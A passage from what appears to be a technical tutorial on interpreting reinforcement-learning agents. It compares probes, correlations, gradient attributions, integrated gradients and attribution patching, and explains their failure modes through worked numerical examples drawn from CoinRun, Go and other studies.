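One feature can predict another's later activity without causing it. Suppose one feature responds to the hazard *x* at once and another responds two steps later, with the same noise as before. If *x* is independent from one step to the next, the first feature predicts the second with a correlation of 0.8 at a lag of 2, but changing the first would not change the second. When behaviour repeats, as in the loops that Li, Wu and colleagues found, even the order of the features becomes unclear. If an agent's stride takes 10 timesteps, a feature that peaks 3 steps before another also peaks 7 steps after it.

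### Decodable information that the agent may not use

A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It may be decodable because the network represents it, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels.

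A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random one. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the hidden layer's 0.1-point gain on the real task may come from memorising. Reducing that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, to 97.2%.

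In an agent's rollouts, the timestep is often the easiest thing for a probe to exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control task gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it only by working out the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. An analyst could run both controls on rollouts from a game by replacing positions with timesteps.

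A probe's score on a control task may not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model's response to a prompt as the probe, which scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network itself may contribute to the score on a random task.

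A probe can also detect a real signal but be labeled incorrectly. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on robots that follow verbal instructions, gives the example of a probe for the position of the target object. If the target was a red mug throughout training, the probe might track the position of the red mug instead. To rule this out, one can change the inputs so that the target is a different object, then test the probe without retraining it.

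*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as evidence that a network really encodes a property. High selectivity does not show whether the network uses that property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

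Allchin ran a related test on agents whose task was to make a string of symbols end in 101. A probe could read the machine's state from their activations, but the agents still played well below the optimum. Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction to indicate a different state, and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Agents from five training runs switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same length in random directions. Two of the five did no better than with random edits, so there is no evidence that they used the probe's direction. Seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state or upcoming observations switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions.

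*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in two language models with one to two billion parameters, the features responsible for a probe's score were mostly different from those that drove the model's text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that ablating a feature chosen for its match to a concept left a robot policy's success rate at 93%, while ablating one chosen for its correlation with the robot's movements cut the success rate by 14 percentage points. Correlation with actions identified an influential feature in this case, but that feature carried little information about any concept.

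### Frequent features and inactive ones

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tested whether features that are active in many frames are important, using an agent that plays Go on a 7-by-7 board. Pravetz grouped the agent's activations into 64 clusters, called concepts, and trained a new policy that received only the number of the current concept. Pravetz then replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept came up.

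The most common concept covered 33.0% of positions, and replacing its moves cut the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Another concept covered 15.4% of positions, but replacing its moves cut the win rate by 48.2 points, from 100% to 51.8%. Relative to how often each concept occurred, replacing the rarer one's moves lowered the win rate about eleven times as much.

This ablation measures how much good moves matter in certain positions, which is slightly different from removing a feature inside the original agent. The opponent was also weak. A policy that made the same choice in every position beat it 97.2% of the time. The exact sizes of the effects might therefore change against a better player, but common situations can still matter less than rare ones. An agent spends most of a CoinRun level running across flat ground, where few decisions matter, and only a few frames deciding when to jump.

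A feature can also closely match a known feature's direction but never be active when it should be. Researchers often count a sparse autoencoder feature as correct if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with a known direction, where 1 means they are parallel. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked such matches in a small artificial model with known features. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 features that the model represented had a match, but 2 of the matching features were never active when the known feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a poorly trained autoencoder, the same was true for 3 of 18 matches.

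The two failures in the good autoencoder had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, ignoring the sign. The artificial model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for the whole line. Because autoencoder features can't be negative, this one was active for the first member of the pair but stayed at zero for the second, so it couldn't be used to detect the second. Yet when Bal forced it to a negative value, the second member rose strongly in the output.

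Bal's abstract gives a much higher failure rate of up to 77%. That figure covers all 22 best matches in an earlier run of the poor autoencoder. On average, only about 11% of the matches in such autoencoders reached a correlation of 0.90. In GPT-2 small, a real language model, 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 matching features was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate, but checking whether a feature is active when its concept is present takes only one pass over the data.

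### When the agent itself relies on a spurious correlation

Like the analyst, an agent can make this kind of mistake, by learning during training to base its actions on something that is only correlated with what matters. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that recommends urgent care for a minor arm injury because arm pain often accompanies heart attacks.

ReCCoVER's developers built a version of this problem into a game in which a taxi takes passengers to their destinations. Each passenger's description usually indicated where they were going. The researchers randomised the stated destination while training one agent, which forced it to rely on the description instead. ReCCoVER looks for states where the agent's value function reaches a local peak, such as just before a drop-off. It then changes one input, such as the destination, and lets the agent play on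 for a few steps.

Poor play after the change may only mean that the task has become impossible. ReCCoVER therefore compares the agent with policies trained on different subsets of the inputs, and flags a state only if one of those policies does much better. In the taxi game, it flagged 4 of the 16 states it examined, all four at drop-off. In a traffic game, it flagged 1 of 2 states. In that state, an agent trained to follow the car in front drove through a red light behind it. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the suggested inputs, ReCCoVER flagged no states. These tests favoured ReCCoVER because the researchers had created the faults themselves and compared only three or four subsets of inputs, including a suitable one. They also examined the agents' inputs rather than their internal features.

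The agent's mistake and the analyst's mistake need different remedies. The passenger's description does cause the taxi agent's choice of destination, so an analyst who reports this is correct, and the agent needs retraining. But an internal feature that responds to the description would also correlate strongly with the destination in ordinary rollouts. An analyst who labelled that feature "destination" would hide the fault that ReCCoVER is meant to find.

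### What recorded rollouts can support

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of correlation with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal. They also examined 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers, and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attribute this mostly to unsettled terminology, since a verb such as "encodes" can be read as a causal claim or as a description of a probe's accuracy.

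Recordings do support some conclusions. A correlation can predict behaviour as long as the same agent keeps playing similar levels. A feature that stayed constant across a set of frames can't explain why the agent jumped in some of them and not in others. The layout of the network also rules out some directions of influence. Recordings can even give the size of an effect if the analyst has measured every common cause, modelled the relationships correctly and seen enough variation in the feature. Those conditions are hard to check, and an analyst who can rerun the network has little reason to rely on them.

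Correlations take little compute and cover the whole network, but the best reason to compute them anyway is that they suggest what each feature might represent. Interventions are hard to interpret without such labels. As Joshi and colleagues point out, people have to work out what the changes in the output mean. A gradient score might show that feature 214 adds 1.5 to the jump logit, but this explains little until someone knows that the feature is active near saws.

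*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in a study of learned simulators of the games Pong and Breakout. In one Pong simulator, a linear probe explained 97% of the variance in the ball's position. The experimenters then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction by different amounts and measured how far the simulator's predictions changed. The probe gave them a direction to push and a reason to expect the ball to be involved. A big enough push in almost any direction changes a network's output, so a test like this also needs random directions for comparison, as in Allchin's experiments.

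Because effects can cancel, testing only the features with the strongest correlations is risky. An analyst with time for 100 interventions could use 80 on those features and 20 on features drawn at random from the rest. If several of the 20 affect the jump logit, some features that matter are ranked too low.

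## Testing the candidates with gradients

An analyst can use gradients to shorten the list of hypotheses from the correlations before testing them by intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes gradients among the methods that only observe a network, since computing a gradient changes nothing inside it. But a gradient score is also a prediction about what some change would do, which an analyst can check by making the change.

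### Scores for a single feature

Let *F* be an output, such as the jump logit, and *f* a feature. The plain gradient, ∂*F*/∂*f*, is the change in *F* per unit of *f* for a very small change in *f*. The gradient depends on the feature's scale. Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 100, and each raises the jump logit linearly by up to 3. Their gradients are 3 and 0.03, although their maximum effects are the same. A feature can also have a large gradient while it is inactive. In a frame with no saw, the saw feature's gradient may still be 3 because activating the feature could raise the logit, even though it isn't doing so in that frame.

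Gradient times activation, *f* · ∂*F*/∂*f*, estimates how much the feature adds to the output in the current frame, or how far *F* would fall if the feature dropped to zero. Both features above score 3 at full activation and 0 when inactive. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces how sparse autoencoder features affect one another in language models, estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero when there is no second input to compare with.

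Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path. If **f** holds all the features of a layer and **f**′ holds their baseline values, the score of feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (f_i - f'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_i}\big(\mathbf{f}' + \alpha(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{f}')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The integrated gradients scores of all the features in the layer add up to *F*(**f**) − *F*(**f**′). Gradient times activation does not guarantee this. Suppose the jump logit is *s* · *g*, where *s* = 2 because a saw is near and *g* = 3 because the figure is standing on solid ground. The logit is 6, but gradient times activation gives 6 to each feature, or 12 in total. On the straight path from zero, the gradient for *s* is 3α, which averages 1.5, so integrated gradients give *s* a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. They also give 3 to *g*. Each score is a feature's share of the output, which can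 differ from the effect of removing that feature. Setting either *s* or *g* to zero here would lower the logit by 6.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a few points. *Understanding RL Vision* used α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the example, those ten values average 0.55, so each feature would score 3.3 and the total would be 6.6. Comparing the total with *F*(**f**) − *F*(**f**′) reveals errors like this one. Using the midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on would give a total of exactly 6.

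For a feature that is a direction *v*, the dot product of the gradient with *v*, written ∇*F* · *v*, is the change in *F* per unit moved along *v*. In the earlier two-neuron example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) responded to saws. If the gradients for the two neurons are 2 and 1, moving one unit along the saw direction changes the logit by 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Moving one unit along the box direction, (0.6, −0.8), changes it by only 0.4. Multiplying ∇*F* · *v* by the activation along *v* in a given frame gives the direction's contribution in that frame. For a sparse autoencoder feature, *v* is the column of *W*_d that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

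A probe's weights can be the wrong choice of *v*. Suppose again that one neuron's activation is a task variable plus noise and another's is the noise alone, so the probe's weights are 1 and −1. When the variable rises by 1, only the first neuron changes. If the logit's gradients with respect to the two neurons are 2 and 1, the logit rises by 2, but the dot product of the gradients with the probe's weights is 1. They differ because the probe's weights are for reading the variable from the activations and don't show how the activations move when the variable changes, which determines the effect on the logit.

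Attribution patching compares two runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the effect of giving a feature its value from another run as

$$(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial f}\bigg|_{f_{\text{old}}} .$$

Suppose the saw feature is 0.9 in one frame and 0.1 in the same frame with the saw deleted from the level. If the gradient is 3, the estimated change in the jump logit is (0.1 − 0.9) × 3 = −2.4. If the feature consists of several neurons, the analyst computes this product for each neuron and adds the results.

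The scores can also be added across features in the same layer, but not across layers. If the saw feature affects the logit only through a later hazard feature, each may score −2.4. Their sum would be −4.8, but deleting the saw feature lowers the logit by only 2.4.

### The influence of one feature on another

An analyst can use any of these scores to explain an internal feature by putting that feature in the place of *F*. If *f*ᵢ is a feature in an earlier layer and *g*ⱼ a feature in a later one, the derivative

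$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i}$$

is the influence of the earlier feature on the later one for a small change. The table of these derivatives for all pairs is called the Jacobian. For layers that are further apart, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of the steps between them.

The Jacobian changes from frame to frame. Suppose a later feature is *g* = max(0, 2*s* − *e*), where *s* is a saw feature and *e* is an enemy feature. When *s* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the derivative of *g* is 2 with respect to *s* and −1 with respect to *e*. When *s* = 1 and *e* = 3, both derivatives are zero, because 2*s* − *e* is negative and a small change to either feature leaves *g* at zero. An analyst should therefore report how often an influence is present as well as its average size.

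Nanda expects internal features to be useful endpoints in very large models. The approximation tends to get worse with more layers between the feature and the endpoint, so it can help to understand a late feature first and work backward from it.

A Jacobian sums the effects of every route from one feature to the other. To isolate a route, the analyst blocks the others with a stop-gradient, which treats a chosen activation as a constant during the backward pass. In the earlier braking example, a saw feature *f* added 3*f* to the jump logit and also activated a braking feature *b* = *f* that subtracted 3*b*. The total gradient of the jump logit with respect to *f* is 3 − 3 = 0, which hides both effects. A stop-gradient on *b* gives 3, and one on the direct link gives −3.

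A stop-gradient doesn't change the activations, so the network stays in a state that occurred in play. But the number of routes grows quickly with each added layer. Three successive layers of 32 channels have 32³ = 32,768 routes through one channel per layer, so it is more practical to isolate only the routes in the list of hypotheses.

Edge attribution gives a score to each link between two components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it to find the parts of a language model responsible for a task. If *m* is the signal that one component passes to another, the score of the link is

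$$(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial m} .$$

Syed and colleagues average the absolute value of this score over many pairs of inputs, sort the links and keep the top *k*. In the braking example, changing *f* from 1 to 0 gives the direct link to the logit a score of −3 and the link to the brake a score of 3. These cancel in the score for *f* as a whole, which is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes scoring a component by adding up the absolute scores of its links, which gives *f* a score of 6.

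Applying edge attribution to an agent requires deciding what counts as a component. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) shows how to define components and links for fully connected, convolutional and state-space networks, the last of which carry a hidden state from step to step. In agents that process images, channels are a reasonable compromise between treating every number as a component, which would take too much computation, and treating the whole network as one component, which would explain nothing. The signal *m* is then one channel's contribution to the sum that enters another channel.

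Most of this work has been on language models. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Poupart, Beynier and Maudet still listed this kind of search as future work for agents whose policy and value function share layers. They suggested using it to extract the part of the network that serves the policy.

### Choosing the output

A feature's score applies only to the output it was computed for, so the choice of output can change which features seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports little consensus on method in activation patching research and compares several ways of measuring the output.

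A single logit is the simplest quantity to differentiate, but it only matters relative to the other logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If increasing a feature by 1 adds 1 to every logit, the jump logit's gradient with respect to that feature is 1, yet the feature has no effect on how often the agent jumps.

The difference between two logits avoids this problem. The jump logit minus the logit for walking on is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In CoinRun, though, three of the nine actions include pressing up, so no single logit stands for jumping. If *z*ₐ is the logit of action *a* and *U* is the set of those three actions, a better output is

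$$F = \log \sum_{a \in U} e^{z_a} - \log \sum_{a \notin U} e^{z_a},$$

which is the log odds of pressing up. The version in *Understanding RL Vision* has another complication. The figure jumps only after the next action that does not include up, so the decision to explain comes before the jump is visible.

The difference between two logits can rise because one rose or because the other fell. A feature that raises the jump logit relative to the walk logit may only suppress walking, so it helps to look at each logit separately before claiming that the feature promotes jumping.

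Probabilities are less suitable than logit differences. Suppose the difference between two logits rises from −6 without a saw to 6 with one, and one feature supplies 3 points of that 12-point increase. Adding that feature alone to the frame without a saw raises the probability of a jump from 0.2% to 4.7%. This is less than a twentieth of the total change in probability, though the feature supplies a quarter of the change in the logit difference. Nanda recommends against probabilities for this reason.

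Another option is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy is from the original one and is zero only when they match. It covers every action at once, but it does not work with a plain gradient. As Syed and colleagues point out, the divergence is at its minimum in the unmodified run, so its gradient there is zero for every feature. Integrated gradients can still use it, because most points on the path lie away from the unmodified run. The reason *Beyond Patching* gives for doing so is that researchers usually use KL divergence to judge the effect of removing parts of the network.

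For many agents, scores can also be computed for the value function. *Understanding RL Vision* describes positive scores for it as good news about reaching the coin and negative scores as bad news. At one timestep, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85%. The scores showed that most of the drop came from the agent's own figure, crouching against a mottled background, which the network had mistaken for a buzzsaw. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so an analyst who wants to explain actions should also compute scores for the policy.

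The researchers also used value scores to choose features. They computed the scores of one layer's channels on a few thousand frames, separated the positive and negative parts, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to those parts instead of to the activations. When the number of features was small, this usually picked out more important ones. Unlike activations, the scores reflect whether a channel's response matters as well as what the channel responds to.

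Some scores had an unexpected sign. In one frame, the channel for buzzsaws had a positive score at one position and a negative score at an adjacent one. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because some features of the game occur together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the end of the level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, a network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give nearly the same predictions in play. A negative score for the wall would correctly describe the second network, but it would not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

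### Choosing the baseline and the frames

The baseline determines which change the score measures. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 in frames without a saw and 5.5 in frames with one, and its gradient is 2. In a frame with a saw, a baseline of zero gives a score of 5.5 × 2 = 11. A baseline taken from the same frame without the saw gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which measures only the change due to the saw.

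Zero is a natural baseline for features that follow a rectifier, because these features are zero when what they respond to is absent. *Understanding RL Vision* used a zero baseline for this kind of layer, and the value estimate with all activations set to zero was of the same order as the average estimate. In a recurrent hidden state, zero may have its own meaning. For example, if a neuron is −1 when the figure moves left and 1 when it moves right, zero may mean that the figure is still.

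The feature's mean is a reasonable baseline if no value stands for absence. A mean baseline also gives absence a nonzero score. For example, a saw feature that is 1 in half of all frames and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.5. With a gradient of 3, it scores 1.5 in frames with a saw and −1.5 in frames without one.

A paired frame, such as the one without the saw, is usually the best baseline. Nanda finds such pairs laborious to construct for language models, partly because the words in the two texts have to line up. A simulator makes this easier, since the analyst can save the game state, delete the saw and redraw the frame. The two frames should differ in only one respect, because deleting a saw together with the ledge it stands on would mix their effects.

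The choice of frames matters because the same network can compute its output differently in different situations. Sun measured this in a two-billion-parameter language model that added pairs of numbers. Sun sorted the problems into 64 sets by the number of digits in each number and scored more than 79,000 links on each set. When a rank correlation of 0.6 between two sets' scores counted as a match, the sets fell into about five groups, including one for problems with a longer first number and one for problems with a longer second number. When the threshold was 0.4, all 64 sets formed a single group, so some links probably mattered for addition in general.

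An agent may likewise use different links for saws, enemies and gaps, so it is better to score each situation separately. It also helps to score frames just before a decision apart from frames where the figure is only running. Unusual frames are worth examining separately too, because a few with extreme scores can distort an average. In the frame where the network mistook the figure for a buzzsaw, most features had large positive and large negative scores at once, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

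*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution patching as an average of the scores that keeps their signs, whereas Syed and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the jump logit when a saw is ahead and subtracts 2 when the saw is behind. If both situations are equally common, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 2. The absolute average is better for finding features that matter, but it never cancels noise. A feature whose scores are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has an absolute average of about 0.8 however many frames the analyst adds.

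Reporting both the signed and absolute averages, along with the share of frames with a positive score, avoids most misunderstandings. When the baseline is the mean and the gradient is constant, the signed average is always zero, so only the absolute average is useful. An analyst also has to choose between signed and absolute scores when adding up a channel's scores over positions within a frame. Adding signed scores would partly cancel the two neighbouring scores of the buzzsaw channel.

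### What the scores cost

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of frames, regardless of the number of components. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component.

The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* has 912 components, made up of 144 channels in its convolutional layers and 768 neurons in the hidden layers after them. With 1,000 pairs of frames, patching every component separately would take 912,000 forward passes, while attribution patching would take the equivalent of about 4,000. The network also has 3,584 links between channels in neighbouring convolutional layers, and patching all of these separately would take almost 3.6 million passes.

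In a small network like this one, even the larger numbers may be manageable, but they soon become impractical in language models. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token text in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

The other scores take more or less compute than attribution patching, depending on how many passes they need. Gradient times activation needs one forward and one backward pass per frame. Integrated gradients with ten steps need about ten of each, although Sun used five steps because earlier work had found five sufficient in practice. A Jacobian needs one backward pass for each later feature, so it makes sense to compute it only for later features on the list.

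In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) propose using attribution patching as a filter and then patching the components that pass. Nanda also sees attribution patching as a way to find hypotheses, not confirm them. Missing an important feature is worse than passing an unimportant one, because patching will catch only the second mistake. Gradient scores miss some important features, especially where the output has stopped responding to small changes.

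### Four features of one agent

An artificial agent with a known formula shows how correlations and gradients complement each other. Its jump logit is

$$y = 3a + 4c .$$

Feature *a* is 1 when a hazard is ahead, which happens in half of all frames, and 0 otherwise. Feature *b* is a copy of *a* with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, and no part of the network uses it. Feature *c* is 1 during an event that occurs in 1% of frames, independently of the hazards. Feature *d* is unrelated to everything else.

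The variance of *a* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the variance of *c* is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The variance of the logit is therefore 9 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.0099 ≈ 2.41, and its standard deviation is about 1.55. The correlation of *a* with the logit is (3 × 0.25)/(0.5 × 1.55) ≈ 0.97, and the other correlations are calculated the same way. The last two columns give the average of gradient times activation.

| Feature | Correlation with *y* | Gradient | Average score, all frames | Average score, frames with the rare event |
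|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, hazard | 0.97 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *b*, noisy copy | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, rare event | 0.26 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| *d*, unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features *a* and *b* would pass the earlier correlation cutoff of about 0.33, while the gradient test selects *a* and *c*. So *a* passes both tests, *b* passes only the correlation test, *c* passes only the gradient test, and *d* passes neither.

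Feature *a* is both correlated and attributed, so it is the best candidate for an intervention. The analyst should first check that its correlation and gradient have the same sign. A feature that lowers the jump logit but is active near saws would have a negative gradient, yet it would correlate positively with the logit because saws raise the logit by other routes. The correlation would then give the wrong direction of influence. Matching signs do not prove that the feature's label is right, since the gradient would be the same if *a* responded to ledges rather than hazards.

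Feature *b* is only correlated with the jump logit. The two probably share a cause, and a Jacobian can help find it, since the derivative of *b* with respect to *a* is 1. Before dropping *b*, the analyst should compute the gradients of the other logits, the value function and the next hidden state with respect to *b*, because it may affect one of those. A few interventions are also worthwhile, in case larger changes to *b* have an effect that the gradient misses. Even if *b* affects nothing, someone monitoring the agent can still use it to detect hazards.

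Feature *c* is attributed only. Its correlation with the logit is weak because the event is rare, but during the event it adds more to the logit than any other feature. The next step is to collect frames in which *c* is active, or build levels that contain the event, and find out what those frames have in common. If the analyst records rollouts in which the event occurs half the time, the correlation of *c* with the logit rises to 0.8 and that of *a* falls to 0.6, although the agent has not changed and the gradients are still 4 and 3.

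Averaging over all frames would also have hidden *c*, whose average score is only 0.04. Ranking features by their average score over the frames in which they are active avoids this. A feature might also be attributed but not correlated for other reasons. A confounder may be cancelling its correlation, in which case the analyst should look for it. Or the feature may hardly vary, in which case it can have a large gradient without accounting for any difference between frames.

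Feature *d* is neither correlated nor attributed, so it can go to the bottom of the list, with the features that the analyst samples at random for intervention. It may still have an effect. The saw feature in the braking example would end up in the same group, although absolute link scores would find it.

### Testing on new rollouts

The rollouts that suggested a hypothesis are poor evidence for it, because the analyst chose the hypothesis for how well it fitted them. Among 1,000 features with no relation to the jump logit, the largest correlation in 202 effective frames would typically be about 0.24, nearly as large as the 0.26 for *c*. In new rollouts, the chance correlation would fall towards zero, while the correlation for *c* would on average stay at 0.26.

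Gradients have no sampling error within a frame, but their averages depend on which frames the analyst recorded. The analyst can also choose among many versions of the scores. Three outputs, three baselines and two ways of averaging give 18 rankings of the same features. Reporting only the most striking ranking would exaggerate the evidence, just as picking the largest of 1,000 correlations does.

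The remedy is to set aside some levels at the start, for example 400 out of 1,000, and use the other 600 to label features, choose the output and baseline, and rank the hypotheses. The analyst writes down the predictions before opening the reserved levels. The reserved levels need to contain enough of the rare events on the list, so the analyst may have to generate extra levels.

A harder test is to use levels of a different kind from those used to label the feature. Nanda gives the example of induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated text. If someone finds these heads using ordinary text and correctly predicts that they will also continue repeated strings of random words, that is strong evidence, because the prediction could easily have failed. It would be much weaker evidence if the person had also used such strings to find the heads. Similarly, an analyst could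 label an agent's hazard feature using levels with saws and then test it on levels with lava.

A prediction should state the size of the effect and the situation in which it occurs, so that a test can prove it wrong. For the artificial agent, one prediction is that setting *c* to 0 during the rare event lowers the jump logit by 4. Another is that setting *b* to 0 leaves the logit unchanged in every frame, however strongly *b* and the logit are correlated.

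## When gradient attributions are wrong

Gradient scores extrapolate from the effect of a very small change, so they fail when a large change has a different kind of effect. The simplest case is a feature whose activation is already higher than needed to produce its effect.

### Saturation

Suppose a feature *h* contributes to an agent's jump logit through

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - h).$$

When *h* is between 0 and 1, *y* equals *h*. Above that, *y* stays at 1. In a frame where *h* = 2, a small change to *h* doesn't change *y*, so the gradient is 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting *h* to 0 will change *y* by (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. But *y* actually falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1.

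Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 avoid this error. As *h* rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in *h*, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the feature's full contribution.

Saturation may well be common in the frames that matter most. When a saw is very close, the saw feature could be far above the level at which the jump logit stops rising, so its gradient would be zero just before the agent jumps.

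Two features can also saturate an output together. Let *y* = min(1, *h*₁ + *h*₂), with both features at 1. Both gradients are 0, and setting either feature to 0 leaves *y* at 1 because the other is enough. Setting both to 0 lowers *y* to 0. Integrated gradients from zero give each feature a score of 0.5. So integrated gradients may disagree with a patch of a single feature because another feature can make up for the patched one, and both results may be correct.

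### Curvature, baselines and noise

An attribution score can have the wrong sign when the logit is a curved function of the feature. Suppose *h* measures how near a saw is, from 0 to 1, and the jump logit is *y* = 4*h*(1 − *h*), which peaks at the best moment to jump, *h* = 0.5. At *h* = 0.9 the gradient is −3.2, so attribution patching predicts that setting *h* to 0 will raise the logit by 2.88, but doing so lowers it by 0.36.

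Integrated gradients handle this example too, but their scores depend on the baseline. In the saturation example, the score is 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from any baseline between 1 and 2. Each score is correct for the change it measures. But an analyst who used the feature's mean in their recordings, say 1.2, as the baseline might conclude that the feature does nothing.

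The path from the baseline can also pass through combinations of values that the agent never produces. Suppose a saw feature *s* and an enemy feature *e* are never active together, and the output contains a term 10*se*. That term is 0 in every frame, so it never affects play. But on the straight path from a frame with an enemy (*s* = 0, *e* = 1) to a frame with a saw (*s* = 1, *e* = 0), both features are 0.5 at the halfway point and the term reaches 2.5. Because of this term, integrated gradients still give the saw feature a score of 5 and the enemy feature a score of −5.

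Gradients can also be noisy, varying sharply between nearly identical inputs. As an exaggerated example, let *y* = *h* + 0.05 sin(100*h*). Raising *h* by 1 always raises *y* by between 0.9 and 1.1, but the gradient swings between −4 and 6. Averaging gradients reduces the noise slowly. With ten points at random places on the curve, the typical error of the average would still be about 1.1, as large as the effect itself.

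### How well the scores match real patches

Syed and colleagues used both attribution patching and activation patching to score the links between components of a small language model. The model completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. The R² between the two scores was 0.27, so the attribution scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effects measured by activation patching. The slope of the fitted line was 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

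The slope alone is weak evidence that all the attribution scores were double the real effects, because noise in the scores also flattens a fitted line. In an ordinary least-squares fit, dividing the slope by the square root of R² gives the ratio of the real effects' standard deviation to that of the scores. Here that is 0.531/0.52 ≈ 1.02, so the real effects varied about as much as the scores did. It seems more likely that the most extreme scores were exaggerated than that all of them were doubled.

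The outliers the researchers examined fit this interpretation. When they gradually moved one link's signal from its original value to its replacement, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the total change. The other outliers showed the same curve, and all of these links began at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words and their positions. The researchers' explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, like the mixture of saw and enemy above.

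Yet the same scores recovered circuits well, where a circuit is the set of links that earlier researchers had identified by hand as responsible for a task. On two of three tasks, attribution patching separated links inside the circuit from links outside it better than a slower search based on activation patching did.

Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires the important links to rank above the others. Suppose 5 of 100 links each have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none. If one of the five scores 20, the other four score 1 and the rest score 0, the top five links are right even though R² is only about 0.27. Syed and colleagues also used different standards for the two comparisons. They compared the circuits with human findings, which they describe as imperfect, and the scores with measured effects. The scores are therefore better evidence about which links to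 test than about how much each one matters. In the docstring model, attribution patching alone did worse than attribution patching followed by the slower search on only the links it had kept.

### Attempts to improve the scores

One common correction averages gradients over mixtures of the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* describes a version of edge attribution that does this to reduce saturation. This differs from mixing the values of one layer's features, because every later activation is computed from the mixed input. For an agent, the halfway input would be an image with a half-transparent saw, which never occurs in the game.

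Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead use relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Several of its rules treat part of a nonlinear step as a constant. For example, many language models divide activations by a measure of their overall size, and the rule for this step holds the divisor fixed. The score is still a change in activation multiplied by a coefficient, and relevance patching needs no more passes through the network than attribution patching.

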